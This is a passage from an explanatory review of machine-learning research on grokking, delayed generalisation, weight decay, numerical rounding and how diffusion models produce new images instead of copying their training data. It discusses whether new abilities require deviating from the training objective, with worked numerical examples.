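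These oscillations come before the ability, but the experiment doesn't show that they help produce it. The same question arises for slingshots, which are large spikes in the loss that recur late in training. Notsawo and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Thilak and colleagues in which grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) treats slingshots as a required mechanism that supplies the variation a network needs to settle into a general solution. If this is right, at least one kind of new ability depends on a disturbance.

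More recent experiments make that less likely. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced slingshots in networks without weight decay to rounding errors:

1. The network becomes so confident that the computer rounds the slope for the correct answer to exactly zero.
2. Tiny slopes for the wrong answers remain and push the weights steadily in one direction.
3. When the slope for the correct answer eventually reappears, the training program makes an update that is typically about 50 times larger than the one before, and the loss jumps.

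The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues calculated the loss with more digits, so the updates did depart from the true slope here. The departure may have been useful, because when the task was division instead of addition, each spike came with a step up in accuracy on new examples.

*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) tested whether grokking needs such spikes by using training methods that reduce them. Smaller spikes did not consistently delay grokking, which suggests that it does not require large ones, though spikes may still help in some runs.

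### Internal changes as a warning

Billa looked for precursors of an ability inside the network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from a model's internal states. The probe often succeeded before the model could give the answer itself. Just before the smallest model learned to reverse a sequence, it got 2% of the sequences right, while the probe identified 83% of the individual tokens. This comparison favors the probe, which needs to get only one token right at a time and is trained on the correct answers. Billa also notes that on an easy task, a probe could do well even if the model's weights were still random. The results show that the model contained useful information, but not that it had almost learned the task.

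Billa also measured how many independent directions the internal states used. This number fell sharply within the first 1,000 training steps, before the model learned any of the hard tasks, and then partly recovered. The fall is a weak warning of a new ability because it happened at about the same time for every task. In the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, it came about 49,000 steps before a logical deduction ability appeared. A smaller Pythia model went through the same change, but its accuracy on that task peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

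A useful warning must also be absent from training runs where the ability never appears. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested an internal alarm on five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, and found that more sensitive settings gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) found an internal change about 8,400 steps before accuracy on new examples began to rise. The delay depended on weight decay, and three runs without weight decay never generalised.

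### Forecasting when a model will learn to copy

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) ran a stricter test on an ability whose mechanism is already known. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy from earlier text using induction heads. Howe recorded when each model became good at copying and when it formed the previous-token head, the earlier-layer head that induction heads rely on.

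In these runs, internal structure predicted when copying would appear much better than early behaviour did. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and models that formed it earlier nearly always copied earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but only 50 steps before copying appeared. Small early improvements in copying barely correlated with when the full ability appeared (−0.03).

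Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 out of 10 models with a different width and less repetition in their data, and in 9 out of 10 trained on a different language. Halving either the step size or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step gap. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came about 84% of the way to the ability, and Howe has no confirmed explanation for this proportion.

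The control runs used models that could not learn to copy in this way. Ten models trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer, too few for an induction head to work. None of the 15 runs produced a false alarm.

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for something other than copying. In ten runs that blocked copying, the previous-token head still formed, so the rule gave a false alarm every time. Requiring some early improvement in copying at the same moment as the head removed all ten false alarms. In ten other runs where copying could develop, this combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before copying did and ranked the models perfectly. Early behaviour had failed as a forecast by itself, but it was informative when combined with the internal structure.

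Evidence from larger models is consistent with this order but less precise. After training on a billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. It could copy by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. Public models usually come from one run per configuration, so researchers can't use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds. Howe's main experiments cover only one ability in small models. For most abilities, nobody knows which internal structure to look for.

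The false alarms show that a previous-token head is not enough to produce copying. The one-layer models failed to copy, which suggests that copying in this set-up needs both steps of the mechanism. But the head is a different prerequisite from the deviation in the original claim. It formed through ordinary training to predict the next token, and the models did not need to produce unusual outputs first. It never formed in the language without repetition, where it would not have reduced the loss.

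## Are random noise and regularisation needed to find a general rule?

The networks in the previous section found their solutions through ordinary training, which is partly random. It starts from random weights and usually estimates each slope from a random batch of examples. Engineers often add weight decay as well. If networks couldn't find general rules without randomness or weight decay, the claim that new abilities require deviating from the training objective would be partly true.

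### Why identical neurons stay identical

Some difference between the starting weights is necessary for many tasks. For example, a network with two neurons might have to learn the absolute value of a number, so that 1 and −1 both give 1. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's answer is the sum of the two outputs. It can do the task perfectly with weights of 1 and −1, because the first neuron then handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones.

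Suppose both weights start at 0.2. For the input 1 the network gives 0.4, which is too low. For −1 it gives 0, and a small change in either weight makes no difference because neither neuron is active. The slope of the average squared error is −0.6 for each weight, so a step size of 0.1 moves both to 0.26. Because the neurons are still identical, they also get the same update at every later step. Both weights end at 0.5, where the network gives the right output for 1 but still gives 0 for −1, and its two identical neurons can do no more than one neuron could.

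If the weights start at 0.2 and −0.2 instead, the first step moves them to 0.28 and −0.28, and they eventually reach 1 and −1. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. Random starting weights are a convenient way to do it, but an engineer could also choose 0.2 and −0.2 by hand. Starting weights of 0.2 and 0.3 also differ, but both stay positive, and the network never learns to handle −1.

Noisy updates would not make the identical neurons differ, because the slope is the same for both whichever example the program picks. The simplest way to make them differ is to give them different starting weights. Choosing those weights is not a deviation in any of the five senses, since the training objective doesn't specify a starting point.

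### Training on exact slopes

Noise in the updates is a more serious candidate. Many researchers believed it was essential to the success of neural networks, because it seemed to steer training towards solutions that work on new data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 in the usual way, with batches of 128 pictures, and then with exact slopes calculated from all 50,000 training pictures at every step.

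At first the exact slopes did much worse. The researchers then changed the training method in stages:

| Training method | Number of updates | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All pictures at every step, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with adjusted step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the size of each update | 3,000 | 93.85% |
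| Also a penalty on slopes, with larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same penalty on smaller groups of pictures | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Part of the original gap arose because the exact method made fewer updates. Both methods went through the data 300 times, but the exact method made only one update per pass. Even after the change to 3,000 passes, it made far fewer updates than ordinary training and used much more computation.

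The penalty in the last two rows was a replacement for the noise. Earlier mathematical work had shown that training on small batches behaves roughly as if the loss contained an extra term:

loss + (η/4) × (average squared size of the slope on each batch)

where η is the step size. The one-weight network from the first section shows what this term measures. At w = 3 the overall slope is zero, but only because the slopes on its two examples are 2 and −2 and cancel out. A large network has many weight settings with a similarly low loss, and the extra term favours those where the slope is small on each batch separately. Geiping and colleagues wrote this term into the objective and calculated it on fixed groups of pictures, which involved no random sampling.

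Other comparisons suggest that randomness itself did not cause the improvement. Adding random noise to the exact slopes gave accuracies of only 61% and 79%, depending on the type of noise, while small batches in the same order on every pass still gave 95.25%. Adding the penalty to ordinary small-batch training hardly changed the result (95.81%), as one would expect if small batches already had the penalty's effect.

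In these runs, the program still randomly flipped and cropped the pictures. To remove this randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of every picture before training and kept them fixed. Training with exact slopes and the penalty then scored 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for small batches on the same pictures. The starting weights were still random, but everything after that was deterministic apart from tiny computing errors.

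So this ability does not require noisy updates. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether it requires an added penalty, since the final method used one to replace the noise. The version without the penalty reached 93.85%, and limiting the size of an update doesn't change its direction, so most of the ability did not depend on the penalty. But Geiping and colleagues kept weight decay throughout. Experiments on grokking, or delayed generalisation, better separate the effects of noise and regularisation.

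### A network that learns to add on a circle

The standard grokking task is modular addition, the remainder task from the previous section. With a modulus (the number to divide by) of 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every update used the whole training set, so there was no gradient noise. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 updates, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

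A network can get the training pairs right in two ways. It can store the answer to each pair separately, like a table, which doesn't help with pairs it hasn't seen. Or it can learn a rule that works for every pair. The loss on the training data is close to zero either way.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the network's weights:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine.
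2. It adds the angles of the two numbers with standard identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the remainder comes out automatically.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. This cosine is 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At k = 1, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is one too high scores 0.998. The network avoids this by combining five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that is one too high would score about −2.

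The researchers checked this account by changing the network's output. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the network did better with only the part the rule explains.

Four more networks with different seeds learned the same method but used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Many sets of frequencies work about equally well, and the starting weights influence which set a network ends up with, so this is another example of symmetry breaking.

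The rule formed gradually. To follow its growth, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. A network that relies on stored answers should hardly suffer from this, while one that relies on the rule should suffer badly. They found three stages:

- Up to about update 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
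- From 1,400 to 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage. Performance with only those frequencies improved, but the full network's loss on new pairs stayed flat.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the stored answers faded and the loss on new pairs dropped suddenly.

The network had therefore learned most of the rule before its accuracy on new pairs jumped, which happened once the memorised answers no longer interfered. As in the sparse parity experiments, slow progress that did not show up in accuracy led to a sudden improvement.

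### Why weight decay can favour the rule

These networks were trained with weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, the network memorised the training pairs but never generalised, and the rule did not appear to form. In this case, finding a general rule seems to depend on weight decay, which is an addition to the training objective.

In its simplest form, weight decay amounts to minimising

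L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where L is the loss on the training data, ‖w‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty is λw, so it pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Once a network fits its training data, L is close to zero and has little slope left. What distinguishes the solutions is then the size of their weights.

The rule for modular addition needs smaller weights than the table. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the sum of squared weights in similar networks. It was typically about 3,900 when a network had memorised the training pairs and about 300 after it had learned the rule. This is probably because a table needs extra weight for every pair, whereas the rule uses the same few frequencies for all of them.

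Results with a smaller modulus fit this explanation. A modulus of 53 gives far fewer pairs to store, so memorising them takes smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the usual weight decay of 1 was too weak to produce generalisation in this case, but 5 was enough.

The delay also has a simple explanation. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analyses weight changes that alter a model's answers to new examples but not to training examples. Suppose a model has two weights. It adds them to answer its only training example, where the correct answer is 2. It subtracts the second from the first to answer a new example, where the correct answer is 0. Weights of 3 and −1 fit the training example but give 4 for the new one, while weights of 1 and 1 are right for both.

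Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training example perfectly, so the loss is the same for both solutions. Weight decay pushes the weights towards the second solution because its sum of squares is 2, compared with 10 for the first. If each update shrinks the difference between the weights by 0.1%, the error on the new example takes about 4,600 updates to fall from 4 to 0.04, while the answer to the training example hardly changes. Halving the strength of the weight decay would double the delay.

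But weight decay doesn't depend on the correct answer to the new example. If that answer had been 4, the first solution would have been right, and weight decay would have turned it into a wrong one. Weight decay helps only when the general rule happens to have small weights.

Penalties other than weight decay can help networks find a general rule when the rule is simple in the way the penalty favours. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to set many to exactly zero. Networks still grokked modular addition. The sum of squared weights went up during these runs, so grokking doesn't always require that sum to shrink.

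Notsawo and colleagues studied a linear problem in which only a few of the inputs matter. A penalty favouring few nonzero weights led training to the right solution, but weight decay alone did not. When they gave the model more layers, training found the solution without any penalty, because gradient descent in a deeper linear model already tends towards solutions with few nonzero weights. A preference for simple rules can therefore come from the structure of the network as well as from the objective.

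### How much weight decay is enough?

Truong and colleagues trained transformers on addition with a modulus of 97 at eight strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds each. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tried six strengths with three seeds each on the same task, but used a wider transformer and fewer training pairs. They computed exact slopes from all the training pairs, whereas Truong's group estimated them from batches of 512. The table gives the number of runs that reached 99% accuracy on new pairs.

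| Weight decay (λ) | Narrower network, half the pairs for training | Wider network, a fifth of the pairs for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 3 |

The failures at low weight decay may be partly because training was too short, so the two experiments don't necessarily show that grokking needs a minimum amount of weight decay. Truong and colleagues derive that the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is again the step size. At λ = 0.1 their networks took an average of 12,700 updates to generalise, so at 0.01 one would expect something like 100,000. They stopped those runs after 15,000 updates, when the weights were still shrinking.

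Manir and Rupa trained for much longer, 400,000 updates, and still saw no grokking at a weight decay of 0.01. But their networks were slower in general. The average delay at 0.1 was already about 200,000 updates, so if the same inverse proportion holds, 0.01 would have needed about two million. These experiments show that weak weight decay slows grokking, but they can't show that it prevents it.

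The upper limit has a different cause. Truong and colleagues say their networks failed at 2.0 and 5.0 because weight decay that strong stops a network from building up the large weights it needs to memorise. The network then never reaches the state from which it would normally move to the rule. Yet the wider network did best at 5.0, with an average delay of 24,000 updates. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but they show that the upper limit isn't the same in every setup.

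The training method changes the useful range even more. Both groups trained their transformers with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Manir and Rupa also trained simpler networks, without attention, by ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. The best setting for these networks was 0.001, and at 0.002 they could not even fit the training pairs.

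The amount of training data also matters. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with the usual weight decay learned the rule straight away when trained on at least 60% of the pairs. Networks can therefore learn modular addition without the long delay seen in grokking, so showing that something is needed for grokking doesn't show that it is needed to find the rule.

### Grokking without weight decay

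Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) for why networks so often fail without weight decay. They used exact slopes and, in their main experiments, no regularisation. In some runs, accuracy on new pairs began to rise and then abruptly stopped improving, which suggested that something was interrupting the learning.

The cause was rounding. A classifier scores each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose three possible answers have scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the scores raises the probability to 0.96 and lowers the loss to 0.04, although the network still chooses the same answer.

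A network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss in this way without learning anything new. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the slope pointed largely in this direction. As the scores grow, the wrong answers contribute less to the total. When the right answer leads by about 17, a computer working at standard precision rounds their contributions away. The loss becomes exactly zero, the slope for the correct answer vanishes, and useful learning stops. The loss spikes that Liu and colleagues studied begin with the same kind of rounding error.

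If this is right, then preventing the rounding should allow networks to generalise without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues tried several ways of doing so:

- They calculated the softmax with more digits. Learning continued for longer and accuracy on new pairs rose further, but on small training sets this was not enough.
- They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked modular addition and other standard tasks with no regularisation, and their weights grew substantially.
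- They removed the part of each update that only rescales the existing weights. Networks then generalised without the usual delay, in one case within 400 updates.

The second change alters the loss formula and the third alters the updates, so neither leaves training exactly as it was. The first change, using extra digits, is the most relevant to the original claim. It brings the updates closer to the true slope of the objective, and the networks generalised better as a result, so a deviation from the objective was preventing the new ability in those runs.

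It also explains much of what weight decay does in this task. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, which keeps the scores too small to cause rounding errors. A squared-error loss has a similar effect because it penalises scores that overshoot their targets. This may be why other researchers had already observed grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained with that loss.

Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing the input. Usually, each number has its own input switch, so a network starts with no information about how the numbers are related, and pairs are easy to memorise. When the researchers instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, memorising became harder, and accuracy on training pairs and new pairs rose together without regularisation.

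### A proof in a simple model

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can occur without weight decay or gradient noise, using an ordinary squared-error loss. Their model has to predict a label of +1 or −1. One input is always the correct label multiplied by a small number ε. The other inputs are random and unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the useful input by the product of two weights, u and v, and each random input by its own weight.

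One experiment has 400 training examples, 360 random inputs, and ε = 0.01. In a dataset this small, some random inputs happen to correlate with the correct labels, and combining many of them fits the training examples well. Because these inputs are much larger than the useful one, the network learns to use them first. Accuracy on the training examples soon becomes high, while accuracy on new examples stays near chance.

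The useful input contributes εuv to the prediction for a +1 label. This contribution grows slowly along an S-shaped curve, at first at a rate proportional to its size, then levelling off as it approaches 1. As it grows, the weights on the random inputs shrink because there is less error left for them to correct. With no weight decay, the model reaches the general rule by minimising its training objective exactly. Training ends at the unique best solution, where the useful input alone determines the prediction.

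Weight decay slows this process down. If the useful contribution starts at 0.01, the formula that Gning and Dohmatob derive gives these approximate times to reach 95% accuracy on new examples, in units of training time:

| Weight decay (λ) | Final contribution of the useful input | Time to 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 3,900 |
| 0.001 | 0 | never |

The useful input is so small that the model needs large values of u and v to use it, and weight decay penalises large values. With weight decay above about 0.00017, the model never reaches 95%.

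The proof also depends on the starting weights. If u and v both start at exactly zero, they stay there, because the slope for each is proportional to the other. Equal nonzero starting values are fine, because u and v, unlike the two neurons in the earlier example, don't have to become different to solve the task.

This example shows that delayed generalisation does not require noise, an added term or a missed optimum. The example is very simple, though, because the useful input is there from the start and the model only has to give it more weight. The transformer that learned modular addition had to construct its sines and cosines first, and Gning and Dohmatob leave the discovery of features to future work.

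### Why the experiments disagree

Whether a network needs weight decay to find a general rule depends largely on which changes to its weights would still lower the loss after it has fitted its training examples. In Kim's account, the network fits those examples perfectly and the loss is flat between the memorised solution and the rule, so only something other than the loss can then move the weights. Weight decay is an obvious choice. Kim says this explanation does not cover grokking without weight decay.

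In Gning and Dohmatob's model, there are fewer random inputs than training examples. The random inputs can get most of the labels right but can't match them exactly, so the model can reduce the remaining error only by relying more on the useful input. The loss itself therefore keeps moving the model towards the rule. When there are more random inputs than examples, they can fit the labels perfectly, so the loss no longer moves the model towards the rule, and accuracy on new examples ends up at chance.

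The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained are an intermediate case. With exact arithmetic, their loss would never reach zero, so it would always have some slope. But following much of that slope only makes the scores larger, and rounding eventually removes the rest. Weight decay, a different formula for the probabilities and a corrected update can each preserve the useful part of the slope.

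Truong and colleagues prove that delayed generalisation requires the memorised solution to have larger weights than the general one, but their proof assumes that weight decay is present and drives the change between them. It therefore does not conflict with the experiments in which networks trained without weight decay generalised while their weights grew.

### A deviation or a different objective?

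Whether an added term counts as a deviation depends on whether the training objective is defined to include it. With plain gradient descent, weight decay can be described either as a departure from the original loss L or as part of the objective, because shrinking the weights at every step is equivalent to running gradient descent on L + (λ/2)‖w‖².

In practice, the equivalence often fails. With momentum, adding the penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights separately give different results. Kim shows that with a common momentum setting of 0.9, adding the penalty to the loss removes the memorised part of the solution about ten times faster for the same λ. AdamW also shrinks the weights separately, and because it rescales the rest of the update, its final weights don't necessarily minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty. So in most of the transformer experiments here, weight decay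 was an extra step in the training procedure rather than a term in a written objective.

The difference between the empirical objective and the population objective matters more than the label. In the earlier model with two weights, suppose that the training example and the new example are equally common in the world. The memorised solution, with weights of 3 and −1, has zero squared error on the training example but an average squared error of 8 over both examples. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 to the loss moves both weights to about 0.9975. The squared error on the training example rises from zero to about 0.00002, while the average over both examples falls from 8 to about 0.00001. The penalty therefore makes the model fit its training data very slightly worse, but fit the population that data came from much better.

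## Must an image generator miss its objective to produce something new?

In the model with two weights, a perfect fit to the training data came with wrong answers to new examples. The effect would be more extreme in diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model that fit its training data perfectly could only return the images it trained on. Working generators do make new images, so they must be missing the optimum of their training objective. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that a network has to deviate from its objective to produce something new.

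### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. During training, the program takes an image x and adds noise to it:

y = x + σz

where z is a list of random numbers, one per pixel, and σ is the noise level. It does this at many noise levels, from barely visible to so strong that the image disappears. The network receives y and has to output x. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and x.

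Different images can lead to the same y, so the network can't always be right. The loss is lowest if it outputs D(y), the average of all the images that could have led to y, weighted by their probabilities. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the formula that connects this average to a quantity called the score:

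score(y) = (D(y) − y) / σ²

The score is the slope of the log probability of y. It gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the noisy image more probable.

To make an image, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the score, shifts the pixels slightly in that direction, lowers the noise level and repeats. Some versions also add fresh noise at each step. As Neogi and Iqbal (2026) explain in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, the versions with and without fresh noise lead to the same distribution of images, so the starting noise can supply all the randomness.

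### Why a perfect model could only copy

For a training set of m images, x₁ to xₘ, a single formula gives the score with the lowest possible loss:

score(y) = (1/σ²) Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − y)

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the probability that y came from image i. Each training image pulls y towards itself, and the nearest one pulls hardest. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that this creates a feedback loop. As y moves closer to one image, that image's weight grows, which strengthens the pull. By the time the noise level reaches zero, y is an exact copy of that image.

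For example, a training set might contain two images with two pixels each, (−1,−1) and (+1,+1), where −1 is black and +1 is white. If the noisy image at σ = 1 is (0.8, −0.3), the formula gives the white image a weight of 0.73 and the black image 0.27, so D(y) is (0.46, 0.46). Both pixels get the same value because they are equal in both training images. The process always returns one of the two training images, (+1,+1) when the noisy values add up to more than zero and (−1,−1) when they add up to less than zero.

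Now suppose a model estimates whether each pixel was black or white from that pixel's noisy value alone. For the same noisy image, its output is (0.66, −0.29), and the process ends at (+1, −1), which is not in the training set. This model returns all four combinations of black and white equally often. With n pixels it can return 2ⁿ images, or 1,024 for ten pixels, while the ideal model still returns only two.

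The second model produces something new because it can't represent the ideal score. Both models start from equally random noise, so the random starting point doesn't explain the difference.

But most of those 2ⁿ images are random speckle. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates novelty, which means not copying the training images, from fidelity, which means matching the distribution that real images come from. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity.

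### New images from old patches

Several groups have concluded that diffusion models are creative because they miss their objective. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models*, argue that these models can generate because they depart slightly from the optimal score. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, attribute any creativity in the models to imperfect optimisation of the loss. Kamb and Ganguli trace the models' originality to a "failure to achieve the very objective they are trained on", and try to explain why the failures look sensible.

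They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This gives the networks locality, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and translation equivariance, meaning that if the input moves left, the output moves left with it. The ideal score has neither property, because the weights in its formula depend on the whole image and each training image has a fixed position.

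Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score that a network can have under these restrictions:

- With equivariance alone, a model can produce only shifted copies of its training images.
- With locality alone, different parts of a new image can come from different training images, but each part stays in its original position.
- With both, each part can come from any position in any training image.

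The result is a mosaic of overlapping patches. For example, if the training set is one all-black and one all-white image and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels, a finished image can have black and white regions of many shapes. Each pixel only has to match the majority colour in the patch around it.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs and celebrity faces. They gave the networks and the theory's formulas the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. The formulas required no training, but they set the patch size at each noise level to match the trained networks. For the best-predicted type of network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

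Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. The same formulas predicted one such network's images with a median r² of about 0.77 across 100 images, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. The network often turned the mosaic into a more coherent object, which the theory doesn't explain.

The same restrictions also cause mistakes. The networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formulas predicted these errors too. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

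### Why missing the optimum is not enough

A network can miss the optimum in many ways, and most of them don't give good images. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), Levine and Weiss trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and had each generate images from the same noise. The versions differed slightly, for example in the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network so that it can combine information from a larger area.

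| Version of the network | Images it produced |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (less capacity in each layer) | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the image joined together | Faces that ignore position in the image |

The last two versions combine information from an area the same size as the standard version's, so locality can't explain why their images differ. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the built-in tendencies of its architecture suit the true distribution of images.

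They also prove what some simpler networks generate. A linear network can learn only the average image and how the pixels vary together. In the two-pixel example, it would return two equal pixels of any brightness, such as (0.3, 0.3), while the model that treats pixels separately would return (+1,−1). Both models miss the ideal score, but they produce different kinds of new image, and which kind is better depends only on the distribution of real images. The experiments with faces used a small training set, so they are better evidence of how architecture changes the images than of how good full-sized generators are.

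### Stopping before the copying starts

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation applies to networks whose structure prevents them from representing the ideal score. Such a network can reach the lowest loss it can achieve and still make new images. Larger networks can often represent something close to the ideal score. They make new images because training ends before they learn to copy their training images. Engineers call this early stopping when they do it deliberately.

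In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. The networks began to make good images after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training images after about 300 updates per image in the set, which would be 300,000 updates for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. A larger training set therefore gives the model a longer period of making good new images.

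Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional delay in networks with about half a billion weights. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% with 16,384 training images to 100% with the smallest sets. When they stopped training the network with 16,384 images just before copying began, it made no copies, and its images were closer to the real distribution than at any other point in training.

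Their explanation is that the ideal score for a finite training set combines a smooth part, which depends on the general distribution of images, with a small, sharp pull around each training image. Each pull affects only a tiny share of the training data, and this share shrinks as the dataset grows, so gradient descent takes longer to learn these pulls. Favero and colleagues prove this for a simplified kind of model.

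These experiments pass the removal test from the first section. If training continues, the deviation disappears because the model reaches the optimum it had missed, and it stops producing new images. Both groups found that the delay before copying begins still grows in proportion to the size of the dataset when every update uses all the images, so noisy updates are not responsible for it. In Marion and Wu's experiments, smaller batches improved fidelity, but they had little effect on when copying began once the researchers adjusted for the number of images in each update.

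Early stopping isn't always necessary, either. Bonnaire and colleagues describe a third case, in which the network is too small relative to its training set to memorise it, however long training lasts. But such a network still misses the ideal score for its training set. A standard diffusion model with a finite training set therefore provably has to miss that ideal score to produce anything new.

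### A worse fit to the data, a better fit to the world

The main reply is that the ideal score on the training set was never the real target. The loss on the training images is an empirical objective, and a model that misses it may come closer to the population objective. The two-pixel example shows how. Suppose that all four combinations of black and white are equally common in the world, and the training set contains only the two plain ones by chance. At σ = 1, the average squared errors are:

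| Model | On the two training images | On all four images |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score for the training set | 0.46 | 1.75 |
| Each pixel treated separately | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The second model is worse on the training set but is the best possible model on the population. It produces new images because it fits the population. If the population contained only the two plain images, the same model would be worse on both objectives, and its new images would be mistakes.

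Experiments with real photographs suggest that trained networks do move towards the population distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on sets of faces with no images in common, then generated images from the same starting noise. Networks trained on up to 100 faces each copied their own training images. When each network was trained on 100,000 faces, the two produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the images in either set. What they had learned must therefore have come largely from the wider distribution of faces and from their shared architecture.

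Kadkhodaie and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the distribution of images a model generates and the real distribution. The bound depends on how much worse the network is than the best possible method at removing noise across the whole population of images. A network that met the population objective exactly would therefore match the real distribution exactly, and it would make new images because that distribution contains far more images than any training set.

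Bonnaire and colleagues measured the loss separately on training images and on images the network had not trained on. At first, both fell equally. Later, the training loss kept falling while the loss on other images rose, and the network then began to copy its training images. The extra training brought the network closer to its empirical objective and further from the population objective.

Two networks can agree and still both be wrong. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. The networks made nearly identical images until they began copying their training images, but the faces were still partly inconsistent. The researchers also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar that took about 4,000 examples to learn. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only once it had begun to copy, while a model trained on 16,384 learned to produce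 valid new strings before it began copying.

Marion and Wu think researchers have largely explained why diffusion models don't memorise, but not what they learn instead. In one of their experiments, the generated images moved away from the real distribution for a while, even though the training loss was low and the model had not begun to copy training images. A more familiar example is a generated image of trousers with three legs, which neither copies a training image nor matches the real distribution.

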